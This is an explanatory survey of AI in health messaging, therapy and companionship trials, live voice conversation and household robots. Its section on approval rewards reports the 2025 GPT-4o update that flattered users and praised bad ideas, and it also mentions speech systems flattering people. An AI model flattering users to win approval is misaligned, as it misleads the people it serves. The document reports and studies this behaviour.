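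The table gives the share of replies that contained each element. The model figures are averages for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Element of the reply | Clinicians | Models as supplied | Trained on past replies | Trained on improved replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
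| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |

Sarah Preum, who co-wrote the study, says in Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* that when a patient reports pain, clinicians usually ask when it started and how bad it is, while the models tend to go straight to its cause. She calls empathy a "low hanging fruit" for AI.

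Training on 144,000 past conversations made the models diagnose less often but didn't teach them to ask about symptoms, possibly because busy clinicians seldom ask either. The 36% in the table includes replies by clinicians whom the team paid to write ideal answers, guided by a list of good elements. The models asked much more often once the team trained them to prefer drafts that other AI agents had improved, one element at a time.

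Without extra training, the small models also did better when a prompt explained the elements of a good reply. They asked about symptoms in 26% of replies and about medication in 13%, though they still gave a medical assessment in 94%. The team also tested three larger models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on partly artificial messages. With the same instructions, the larger models' choice of elements matched a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did. Models therefore fail to ask partly because they haven't been told what a reply should include, which a developer can change.

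The study measured how far drafts differed from clinicians' replies, so it can't show how many of the extra diagnoses were wrong. Clinicians also differ from one another. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best draft would save a clinician about 26% of the editing, compared with 24% for another clinician's draft.

Studies that rate single messages can easily miss this weakness. Raters give little credit to a question when they will never see the answer, whereas a confident explanation looks complete to them.

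### Trials of AI therapy

Finding out whether a chatbot's good technique helps people get better takes a trial that lasts for weeks. The first trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, an app developed at Dartmouth using dialogues between therapists and patients. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports that symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety and eating problems fell significantly more among people who had the app than among people on a waitlist.

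Three trials published in 2026 were less encouraging. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) compared a chatbot with trained student counsellors. *Anna vs. Judith* tested two AI therapies for social anxiety, one based on CBT and the other on psychodynamic therapy, a talking therapy that looks for hidden emotional conflicts. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring gave people an online self-help course with weekly written feedback on their exercises from either AI or a human.

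| AI support tested | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | 4 weeks, then 4 without reminders | Waitlist | Better |
| Chatbot using GPT-3.5 | 90 young adults | 4 weeks | Student counsellors; no treatment | Not significantly better than no treatment |
| Two AI therapies | 102 adults | 4 weeks | Waitlist | Not significantly better at the end |
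| Feedback on a self-help course | 263 adults | 9 weeks | Human feedback; no feedback; waitlist | No significant difference from human feedback |

*First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) reports Therabot's most quoted results, reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression and 31% in anxiety. These figures compare users' symptoms with their own at the start of the trial. People often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. In *Anna vs. Judith*, the waitlist group improved by about half a standard deviation without treatment, so the AI therapies were not significantly better. A month later, the psychodynamic version was significantly ahead of the waitlist, but the CBT version was not. With about 34 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

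The Dartmouth researchers also call Therabot's results comparable to those of ordinary outpatient therapy. They base that comparison on other studies, because their trial had no group treated by human therapists.

Huang's trial did include human counsellors, disguised as AI. Everyone in both treatment groups believed they were talking to a machine, so the usual preference for messages labelled as human can't explain the results. Anxiety fell by 3.6 points on a 21-point scale with the student counsellors and by 1.9 with the chatbot. The smallest change patients are likely to notice is about three or four points. The chatbot's users stopped improving after two weeks, while the students' clients kept improving. In interviews, some participants called the chatbot formulaic, as one would expect if its replies followed a template.

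This is still weak evidence against current chatbots. GPT-3.5 was already old when the trial took place in 2024, and the chatbot's users started out slightly less anxious, so they had less room to improve. The researchers also picked these participants from a larger project after it had collected its data. But the students had to write like a machine, which probably made them less helpful.

Hlynsson's trial used newer models, and a psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent but never changed one. Social anxiety scores fell from about 40 out of 68 to 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. After adjusting for dropouts, the team estimated a gap of 1.2 points in favour of human feedback, with a plausible range from 5.9 points in favour of human feedback to 3.6 points in favour of AI. The team had decided to call AI no worse only if it could rule out an advantage for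 human feedback of more than 3.3 points, so the result was inconclusive.

The group that got no feedback did about as well as the groups that got it. The course itself may have produced most of the improvement, in which case even poor feedback would have looked as good as a therapist's. But only 20 of the 44 people in the no-feedback group completed the final questionnaire, so the study could also have missed a real benefit from feedback.

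Combining trials gives a more stable estimate. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, published in November 2026, pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 people and found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen chatbot user would have about a 61% chance of being less depressed afterward than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 people showed practically no benefit. Therabot's anxiety result is therefore an exception so far, and may be partly due to its specialised training.

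### Companions and loneliness

Many people use chatbots for company rather than for treatment. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 of its first-semester students. Every day they either texted another new student assigned at random, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

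The human texters had no training, so better writing probably doesn't explain the result. A fellow student also needs company, shares the same new surroundings and might become a friend. We can't tell from the trial whether a chatbot would help someone who has no such person to text.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

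On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. The comparisons between groups are more reliable, but the differences were tiny. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, voice users were less lonely than text users by a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who could choose their own by a similar amount.

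Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. This was the result that worried people most. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more because of it, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused the harm. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than a devoted user of a companion app would spend.

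### When approval is the reward

Companies can easily find out whether users like a reply, for example by counting clicks on a thumbs-up button. If a company uses those clicks as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce replies that people approve of. Suppose a man complains to a chatbot about his sister. The chatbot could agree that she was unreasonable, or it could ask how she would describe the quarrel. If 70% of users approve of the first kind of reply and 50% of the second, training will favour the first, even if the second leads to more reconciliations. Researchers call this habit of excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy".

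On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update also seemed to like it, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI that there was no problem, even though user approval had helped cause the sycophancy.

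*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. The eager version slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but the improvement faded with repeated use. After a month, its effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, and it had no detectable effect on social health.

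This tests sycophancy only indirectly, because friendliness and agreement are different things. Herbener thinks ratings of AI therapists may need new methods to account for sycophancy, because therapists often have to challenge a client's beliefs. A chatbot that never did so could still get high ratings for warmth.

### Why a benchmark is hard to build

To compare two versions of a therapy chatbot, researchers need many people to use each one for weeks. If the better version led by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hlynsson's team planned for 480 people, stopped early with 263, and switched to GPT-5.1 after the first few weeks. By the time the results of a trial like this are published, the company may have replaced the model again.

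There is no answer key either, because the right reply depends on the person. Even experts disagree about general policy. Some clinicians in the Dartmouth study thought that telling patients what to do if things got worse was more of a burden than a help.

Effective treatment can also feel bad at the time. Treatment for social anxiety usually involves facing frightening situations, and 47% of those who answered Hlynsson's final questionnaire about side effects said they had experienced more anxiety. Yet the treatment groups ended up far less anxious than the waitlist group. If an AI model that learned from daily approval had run the course, it might have learned to drop the frightening exercises.

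Researchers would benefit from an early sign that predicts the later outcome. One candidate is the therapeutic alliance, the trust and agreement on goals between a client and a therapist. Therabot's users rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. In Hlynsson's trial, a stronger alliance predicted slightly lower anxiety later, but the link was too weak for researchers to measure alliance instead of the outcome.

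### The alternative to a chatbot

Most people who might use a therapy chatbot can't choose an ideal therapist instead. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot study, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. Those who do find a therapist may get one who scores below the threshold for competence. Doctors are overstretched too. Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth message study, told Connecticut Public that he can face around 500 messages by the end of a week and works until 9:30 at night. Therabot's users often wrote in the middle of the night, when little human help is available.

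For these people, a waitlist is a fair comparison, and a modest benefit for depression would be worth having if it reached millions. But AI therapy still needs staff, who are in short supply. During the Therabot trial, the team stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. At that rate, a million similar users would need about 140,000 safety interventions in eight weeks. Michael Heinz, who ran the trial with Jacobson, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

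There are also cheap alternatives to chatbots. The students at British Columbia felt less lonely after texting each other, which only required someone to pair them up. In Hlynsson's trial, people who worked through the course without feedback ended with an average social anxiety score of 24.4, while the waitlist group stayed at 40.

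## Holding a live conversation

People don't mind if a chatbot supporting them by text takes several seconds to reply, but in a live conversation the timing matters as well as the words. By early 2025 AI could pass for a person in short text chats, but speech has taken longer. The best systems of late 2026 handle pauses and interruptions well in tests but still answer more slowly than people do. In mid-2026 tests, leading systems responded to a caller's words rather than their tone of voice when the two conflicted.

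### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 284 students and online workers. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. Some models got a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a repeat with a 15-minute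 limit and 205 new participants. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
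| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. This may be partly because nobody had coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that people told to play a slangy 19-year-old might have done as well. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was not significantly better than ELIZA, so its success depended on being told what sort of person to imitate.

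Interrogators mostly tested social skills. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The models therefore succeeded at social skills, the half of the old forecast that was supposed to stay hard, although chatting with a stranger for 15 minutes takes little social skill. The interrogators were also amateurs with no prize at stake. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, and an expert who knew these tricks might have caught the models more often.

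The game also didn't test timing. Each player could send only one message at a time, and the researchers delayed the machine's messages according to their length, presumably because an instant reply would have given it away. In speech, the machine's problem is that it replies too slowly.

### Two hundred milliseconds

Stivers and colleagues found in 2009 that people typically leave about 200 milliseconds between one speaker's turn and the next. That is too little time to hear the end of a sentence, think of a reply and start talking, so listeners have to plan their reply while the other person is still speaking and predict when the turn will end. Grammar and intonation help them predict this. For example, a listener wouldn't expect a turn to end after "I'd like a table for".

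The simplest kind of voice assistant can't do this because it is a chain of separate programs. ChatGPT's original voice mode, for example, transcribed the user's speech, generated a text reply and read it aloud, according to Agora, which sells software for live audio.

Suppose such a system waits for half a second of silence to be sure the user has finished. It then needs 0.15 seconds to complete the transcript, 0.4 seconds to write the first few words and 0.2 seconds to start saying them. These made-up but plausible timings add up to 1.25 seconds, about six times the human gap. Engineers can shorten the last three steps, for example by transcribing while the user is still talking, but the half-second wait would remain even if those steps took no time. Cutting the wait to 0.2 seconds would then match human timing, but the assistant would interrupt users who paused to think of a word.

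A single model that takes in sound and produces sound avoids the handovers between separate models. It also receives the speaker's tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. ChatGPT's second voice mode used a model of this kind, but it still waited for the user to finish before responding.

### Models that listen while they speak

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, as people do on the phone. A common design divides time into slices, some as short as 80 milliseconds. In each slice, the model takes in some of the user's audio and produces some of its own, which may be silence. It can murmur "mm-hm", start to answer or stop halfway through a word in any slice, so it doesn't need a separate program to detect when the user has finished.

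The French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi in 2024 and billed it as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model, according to *One model talks another one thinks* (2026). Moshi could hold a conversation but reasoned poorly. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives it 61% for turn-taking but only 4.4% on a set of spoken reasoning questions. PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built on Moshi and released in January 2026, scores 91% for turn-taking but still only 19.1% for reasoning.

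OpenAI dealt with the reasoning problem by using two models. In July, its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a full-duplex model that now runs ChatGPT's voice mode. GPT‑Live keeps the conversation going and passes anything that needs a web search or longer reasoning to another model. Thinking Machines Lab had already paired a fast model for speaking with a slower one for reasoning. Agora tested GPT‑Live as ordinary users experience it and found it slower than the earlier modes to stop talking, but less likely to stop by mistake.

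### Pauses, interruptions and "mm-hm"

Researchers often test these skills with Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks when it talks. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the original version. That version uses 353 clips to test whether the model stays quiet when the user hesitates, and 119 others to test whether it answers when the user has finished. A model must tell the two cases apart to do well on both sets, since one that never spoke would get a perfect score on the first but fail the second. The remaining clips cover interruptions and short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm".

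A later version adds speech that overlaps with the model's own. The user may interrupt, say "mm-hm", or talk to somebody else, or there may be a conversation in the background. The model should stop only for the interruption. The benchmark records whether the model responds to the new speech or resumes what it was saying, and how quickly it stops.

Artificial Analysis uses part of this benchmark for its turn-taking score. Its agent tasks require a model to hold a spoken conversation and get something done through it. The table gives results from its November 2026 leaderboard.

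| System | Date | Spoken reasoning | Turn-taking | Agent tasks | Time to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2024 | 4.4% | 61.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o Realtime | December 2024 | – | 89.8% | 27.9% | 1.49 s |
| GPT Realtime | August 2025 | 83.3% | 93.9% | 30.4% | 0.98 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | December 2025 | – | 44.0% | 22.8% | – |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | By May 2026 | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% | 1.14 s |
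| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | By May 2026 | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 2.99 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | By November 2026 | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 1.34 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | By November 2026 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 68.6% | 1.35 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | By November 2026 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 0.81 s |
| Phonic 1 | By November 2026 | 98.9% | – | 79.9% | 0.61 s |

Voice systems have improved quickly on almost everything except delay. Google's turn-taking score rose from 44% to over 90% in less than a year, and the best agent score rose from 52.1%, by Grok Voice 1.0, to 79.9% in the six months to November. GPT-Realtime-2 led Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but was eleventh by mid-November. However, OpenAI's newest system takes nearly as long to make its first sound as its December 2024 system did. Even the fastest of the systems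 with strong reasoning scores, Eleven Realtime v1 Max, takes 0.57 seconds, almost three times the usual gap between human speakers. Raon SpeechChat responds in 0.04 seconds but answers only 57.5% of the reasoning questions correctly.

The leaderboard has no human score, and people talk over each other too, so it is unclear how close the top score of 98.9% is to human turn-taking. A system that scores in the high nineties can still make regular mistakes in a long conversation, which contains many pauses and interruptions.

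Good turn-taking scores don't guarantee that people enjoy talking to a system, either. Artificial Analysis also runs an arena that rates speech systems by people's preferences, using Elo ratings as in chess. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has the second-best turn-taking score (98.4%) but the lowest rating in the arena. The top-rated system, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning, scores only 72.3% for turn-taking. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the Gemini system in about 84% of direct comparisons. The turn-taking test evidently leaves out a lot of what people care about, such as how the voice sounds.

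It also leaves out whether the model's reply makes sense after an interruption. Suppose a model is reading out a dinner plan and the user interrupts to say that two guests are vegetarian. The model could stop at once, acknowledge this, and then continue with the same roast chicken menu. *EchoChain* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this failure, because earlier benchmarks tested when a model stops and resumes speaking but not how well it reasons afterwards. Faster responses won't fix the problem, because it is a failure of understanding.

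### Does speed cost reasoning?

In May 2026, GPT-Realtime-2 was clearly less accurate when it answered quickly. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (2026) reports that it got 71.8% of the spoken reasoning questions right with minimal reasoning and 96.6% with high reasoning. It took 1.12 seconds to start answering on the minimal setting and 2.33 seconds on the high setting. By November, Artificial Analysis listed the high setting at 1.14 seconds, almost as fast as the minimal setting had been in May. OpenAI may have found a faster way to run the model, or the measurement may have changed.

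Comparing companies gives the same impression. Phonic 1 and Eleven Realtime v1 Max both score almost 99% for reasoning and start talking in about 0.6 seconds. StepAudio 3 Realtime scores about a point higher, at 99.7%, but takes 8.83 seconds to start.

These questions are close to saturation, though, and harder tasks still benefit from more thinking. Gemini 3.8 Live completes 30.1% of the agent tasks in its ordinary version and 68.6% with extended thinking. Extended thinking adds only 0.17 seconds before the first sound, but this may understate the wait for an answer, because a system can start with "let me check that for you" before it has one.

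*D2* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It converted turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones and varied the length of the time slices. With 80-millisecond slices, the version based on Qwen3-Omni began replying after 0.52 seconds, and its replies scored 4.56 out of 5 for quality. With slices of just over a second, it took 1.38 seconds and scored 4.84. Three settings in between scored from 4.61 to 4.67, so longer slices improved quality slightly, with most of the gain at the slowest setting.

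People don't seem to value extra reasoning in casual use. Four models have arena ratings with both less and more reasoning. More reasoning raised one model's rating by two points and lowered the other three models' ratings, including a drop of 108 points for Gemini 3.8 Live. Ordinary requests may be too easy for the extra reasoning to matter.

### When the voice contradicts the words

A caller who says "I'm fine" while crying is probably not fine. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested whether voice systems can use how a caller sounds. They played simulated calls to four commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and recorded what each system did when it had to make a consequential decision.

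According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, all four systems acted on callers' words rather than their tone of voice. They ended calls with crying callers who insisted nothing was wrong, approved bank transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices, and enrolled people whose agreement was plainly sarcastic. A bank clerk who heard fear in a customer's voice would probably ask a question before sending the money.

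All the voices were synthetic, and real crying might have been easier to notice. Most conditions also had only five runs. Still, four systems from three companies made the same mistake in all three scenarios, which is hard to dismiss.

The paper's title says the systems hear but don't listen. If they can recognise fear but ignore it when making a decision, better emotion recognition won't help, and developers will have to train them to act on what they hear. Acting on a tone of voice is harder than naming the emotion in a recording, and harder to turn into a training reward.

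GPT-Live came out two weeks after this study and does better on some related safety tests. *One model talks another one thinks* reports that, on prompts designed to be difficult, GPT-Live flagged 84% of queries about mental health and 98% of those about self-harm, compared with 57% and 72% for ChatGPT's previous voice mode. But the improvement may come entirely from a better grasp of the words. We can't tell how fast the problem with tone is shrinking unless the June experiment is repeated on newer models.

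### Sounding like a person

Things other than delay can also reveal that a speaker is a machine. Li, Gao and colleagues ran a Turing test for speech with nine systems from 2025 in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Volunteers talked to each system for 20 to 60 seconds about everyday topics, often after asking it to play a friend or a parent. Another 397 people then listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human.

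Listeners took the machines for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They correctly recognized real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers evened out the gaps between turns, so slow replies can't explain the difference. They also removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, because interruptions would have made the people too easy to spot.

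The systems had more trouble with how they spoke than with what they said. Raters scored them close to people for logic and for remembering what had already come up, but lower for rhythm, emphasis and emotion. They rarely said "um", hedged or audibly took a breath. They also flattered people. A typical reply to someone who mentioned a five-day trip to Korea might call it "absolutely amazing".

The flat delivery seems to come from the training data. Recorded speech is plentiful, but much of it is read aloud or has both speakers mixed on one track. A full-duplex model needs conversations with each person recorded separately, so it can learn how one reacts while the other is talking. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that existing collections often leave out interruptions and overlapping speech, and describes a set of real conversations recorded on two channels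 to help fill this gap. The flattery more likely comes from training on users' approval, as it did with GPT-4o.

Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. In Jones and Bergen's text game, familiarity with chatbots made no difference. AI speech in 2025 apparently still contained clues that people could learn to notice, whereas AI text no longer did.

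These clues may be disappearing. In October 2026, the company Tavus presented Griffin, a model that talks, listens and gestures on video calls, and said the model had passed a face-to-face Turing test. Infobae's *Una IA convenció a la mitad de quienes hablaron con ella* (2026) reports that 26 of 54 people believed they had spent a minute talking to a human. Tavus' previous system had convinced one of 41.

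Infobae points out that this was not a Turing test. The company told participants that they would be talking to another participant, and only at the end asked whether they had suspected anything. In a Turing test, the interrogator knows that one witness is a machine and looks for signs of it, but more than half of these people said the idea had never crossed their minds. The experiment is a better model of a fraudulent video call, and the result is alarming in that context. It is less impressive as a test of conversation, since just over half the participants said afterwards that they had been talking to AI, although nobody had warned them.

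Griffin's result on an outside benchmark is stronger evidence. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* tests how well a system reads and produces the signals of a face-to-face conversation, such as glances, pauses and laughter. Griffin scored 3.83 out of 5 for how natural its voice and face were, close to the human reference of 3.92 and far ahead of the next system's 2.80. Reading the other person's signals is harder for many models. NVIDIA tested three open-source systems, and all three did slightly or considerably worse when they could see the speaker's face than when they got the same clips without the picture.

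## Robots in unfamiliar homes and robots that learn from practice

In September 2026 a humanoid robot completed 56% of the chores it attempted in 30 homes it had never entered before. It had learned those chores beforehand and learned nothing new in the homes. Other robots improve with practice, some in under half an hour, but people still have to set up the practice and often reset the scene afterwards.

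### How a robot gets its skills

A robot policy is the learned rule that turns a robot's camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. Recordings of teleoperation are the most direct training data, but they are scarce, so developers add other data.

GR00T 2, a robot model that NVIDIA presented in November 2026, learned mostly from video of people, as is usual for such models. According to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026), its training data consisted of 402,730 hours of first-person video of people, 10,184 hours of people working with a hand-held gripper, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. The first-person video makes up 92% of the total. It contains no motor commands, but GR00T 2 can still learn from it how a towel falls, for example, because the model learns to predict the next moments of video as well as the robot's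 movements. It can learn which commands move an arm from the robot data.

Robots learn to balance mostly in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that learned to keep the robot upright from 1,000 hours of human motion data and reinforcement learning in a simulator. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Varied training data helps robots a lot in unfamiliar places. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained versions of its π0.5 model with different kinds of data removed. The full model followed instructions about unfamiliar objects 94% of the time. That rate fell to 80% without pictures and text from the web, and to 33% without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. Removing the web data made no difference with familiar objects.

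Developers usually finish by training the model on examples of the particular chore, then freeze its weights before the robot starts work. This keeps the model the same as the one that passed safety testing. Further training also takes more computing power than most robots carry, and it can cause catastrophic forgetting, as it does in language models.

### Thirty homes and three chores

Figure tested its newest policy, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced on 17 September. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and make a bed.

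Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set in advance. The robot had up to a minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The four corners of a folded towel had to meet within an inch. Any human intervention for safety failed the whole attempt, and so did a single toy left on the floor, because there was no partial credit.

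The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure calls this a "zero-shot" result, meaning one achieved without training on the task or setting in question. Here the term applies to the homes and objects, not to the chores, as 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out. Figure had collected examples of all three chores elsewhere and trained a version of the policy for each. Those versions then stayed fixed, so the robot could not learn from one home to the next.

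Helix 2.5's general training came from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing ordinary tasks, which contributors upload through an app. Figure reports in *Introducing Index* that it has over 44,000 active contributors a week and gets 30 minutes of new video every second. At that rate it would collect a million hours in about 23 days, though some of the video is presumably unusable. Every 1,000 hours include 373 different tasks in 116 places.

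To measure how much Index helped, Figure trained a second policy with the same design and chore examples, but without Index. The second policy succeeded in only 9% of attempts. The graders did not know which policy they were judging, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that watching people helps robots in unfamiliar homes. It is weaker evidence for Index, because the second policy started from random weights. Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text, and a comparison policy that started the same way would have been harder to outperform. However, Figure reports that Helix 2.5, trained on half as many examples of the chores, did as well in the unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site where it had trained.

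### What 56% means for each step

If a chore has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, a 56% success rate for the whole chore implies about 94% per step, because 0.944^10 is about 0.56. The policy without Index would have succeeded at about 79% of steps. Pretraining therefore cut the failure rate per step from about 21% to 6%, which compounded over ten steps to a sixfold difference in finished chores.

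By the same arithmetic, a robot would need to complete each step 99.9% of the time to finish 99% of its chores, so failures at each step would have to become more than fifty times rarer. This calculation is simplified, because real steps are not equally hard or independent. Gulf News reports that the robot could recover from some mistakes, so the 94% is the chance of eventually completing a step, even after a mistake.

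All-or-nothing scoring understates how useful the robot is at some chores. Many owners would be happy if it picked up 13 of 14 toys, but less happy if it left the duvet on the floor.

Epoch AI found in its 2026 review that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Speed matters less if a household robot can work while its owner is out, but the owner has to be able to trust it alone. The time limit of three minutes per towel suggests that the laundry milestone in the 2016 survey, which requires the speed of a shop employee, is still unmet.

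A company can sell a robot before it is reliable by providing human help. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot with what it calls basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through harder chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Remote supervision may get a chore done, but the result is then poor evidence of what the robot can do by itself. Supervision may also let a stranger see inside the home.

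### New tasks from a few demonstrations

Helix 2.5 was tested on familiar chores in new homes. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the test robot. It succeeded 40% of the time with no further training, and 95% after five demonstrations of each task (less than three minutes of robot data per task) and 30 minutes of training on a single consumer graphics card.

NVIDIA's 95% is not comparable with Figure's 56%, because NVIDIA used controlled scenes instead of strangers' homes and many of its tasks were short. Even so, five demonstrations is very few. If the result carries over to ordinary workplaces, a small firm could teach a robot a new job in an afternoon.

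Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 needs even less, just one demonstration by a person lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's context, so the weights do not change. On ten simple tasks, such as unscrewing the lid of a jar or opening a book, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time, according to Le Fil Robotique. With five minutes of data and very brief training, it reached 83%.

Generalist AI says it did not train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn this way. The ability resembles GPT-6 Astra's with unfamiliar games and has the same limit. GEN-1.5's context covers 30 seconds, so someone has to supply the demonstration again once it drops out of the context.

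### Fast movement without learning

A robot can react quickly and skilfully without learning anything. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom together in two minutes. They walk around, balance on one leg and pull the bedding straight between them. Each has to keep adjusting to the sliding fabric and to the other robot.

This is impressive real-time control, as was a robot's half-marathon win in Beijing in April 2026, but all the learning took place beforehand.

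Robot control also has to be faster than language models are. A large language model that reasoned about each step would leave a robot standing still for most of the job. A small version of GR00T 2 runs on a computer inside a humanoid robot and takes 124 milliseconds to choose the robot's next movements. The robot served popcorn successfully in all 48 trials.

### One round of practice

When a policy has only copied people, a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in. Its next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Extra recordings of perfect folding don't show what to do when a half-folded shirt slips. Practice teaches this because it gives the policy data about the mistakes it actually makes.

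*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trains a robot through practice. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, which adds examples of how to recover.

A second network then learns to estimate how long the robot still needs to finish, so the robot can get feedback on every movement instead of only at the end. Suppose the network estimates 60 seconds while a shirt lies crumpled on the table. The robot spends two seconds flattening a sleeve, and the estimate drops to 50. That is eight seconds less than the expected 58, so the movement counts as good. If the robot had crumpled the sleeve and the estimate had risen to 75, the movement would have counted as bad.

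The policy then trains on all the movements, each labeled good or bad. Movements by the human expert always count as good. When the robot goes back to work, the label is always set to "good", so the policy produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. The next round begins with the improved policy.

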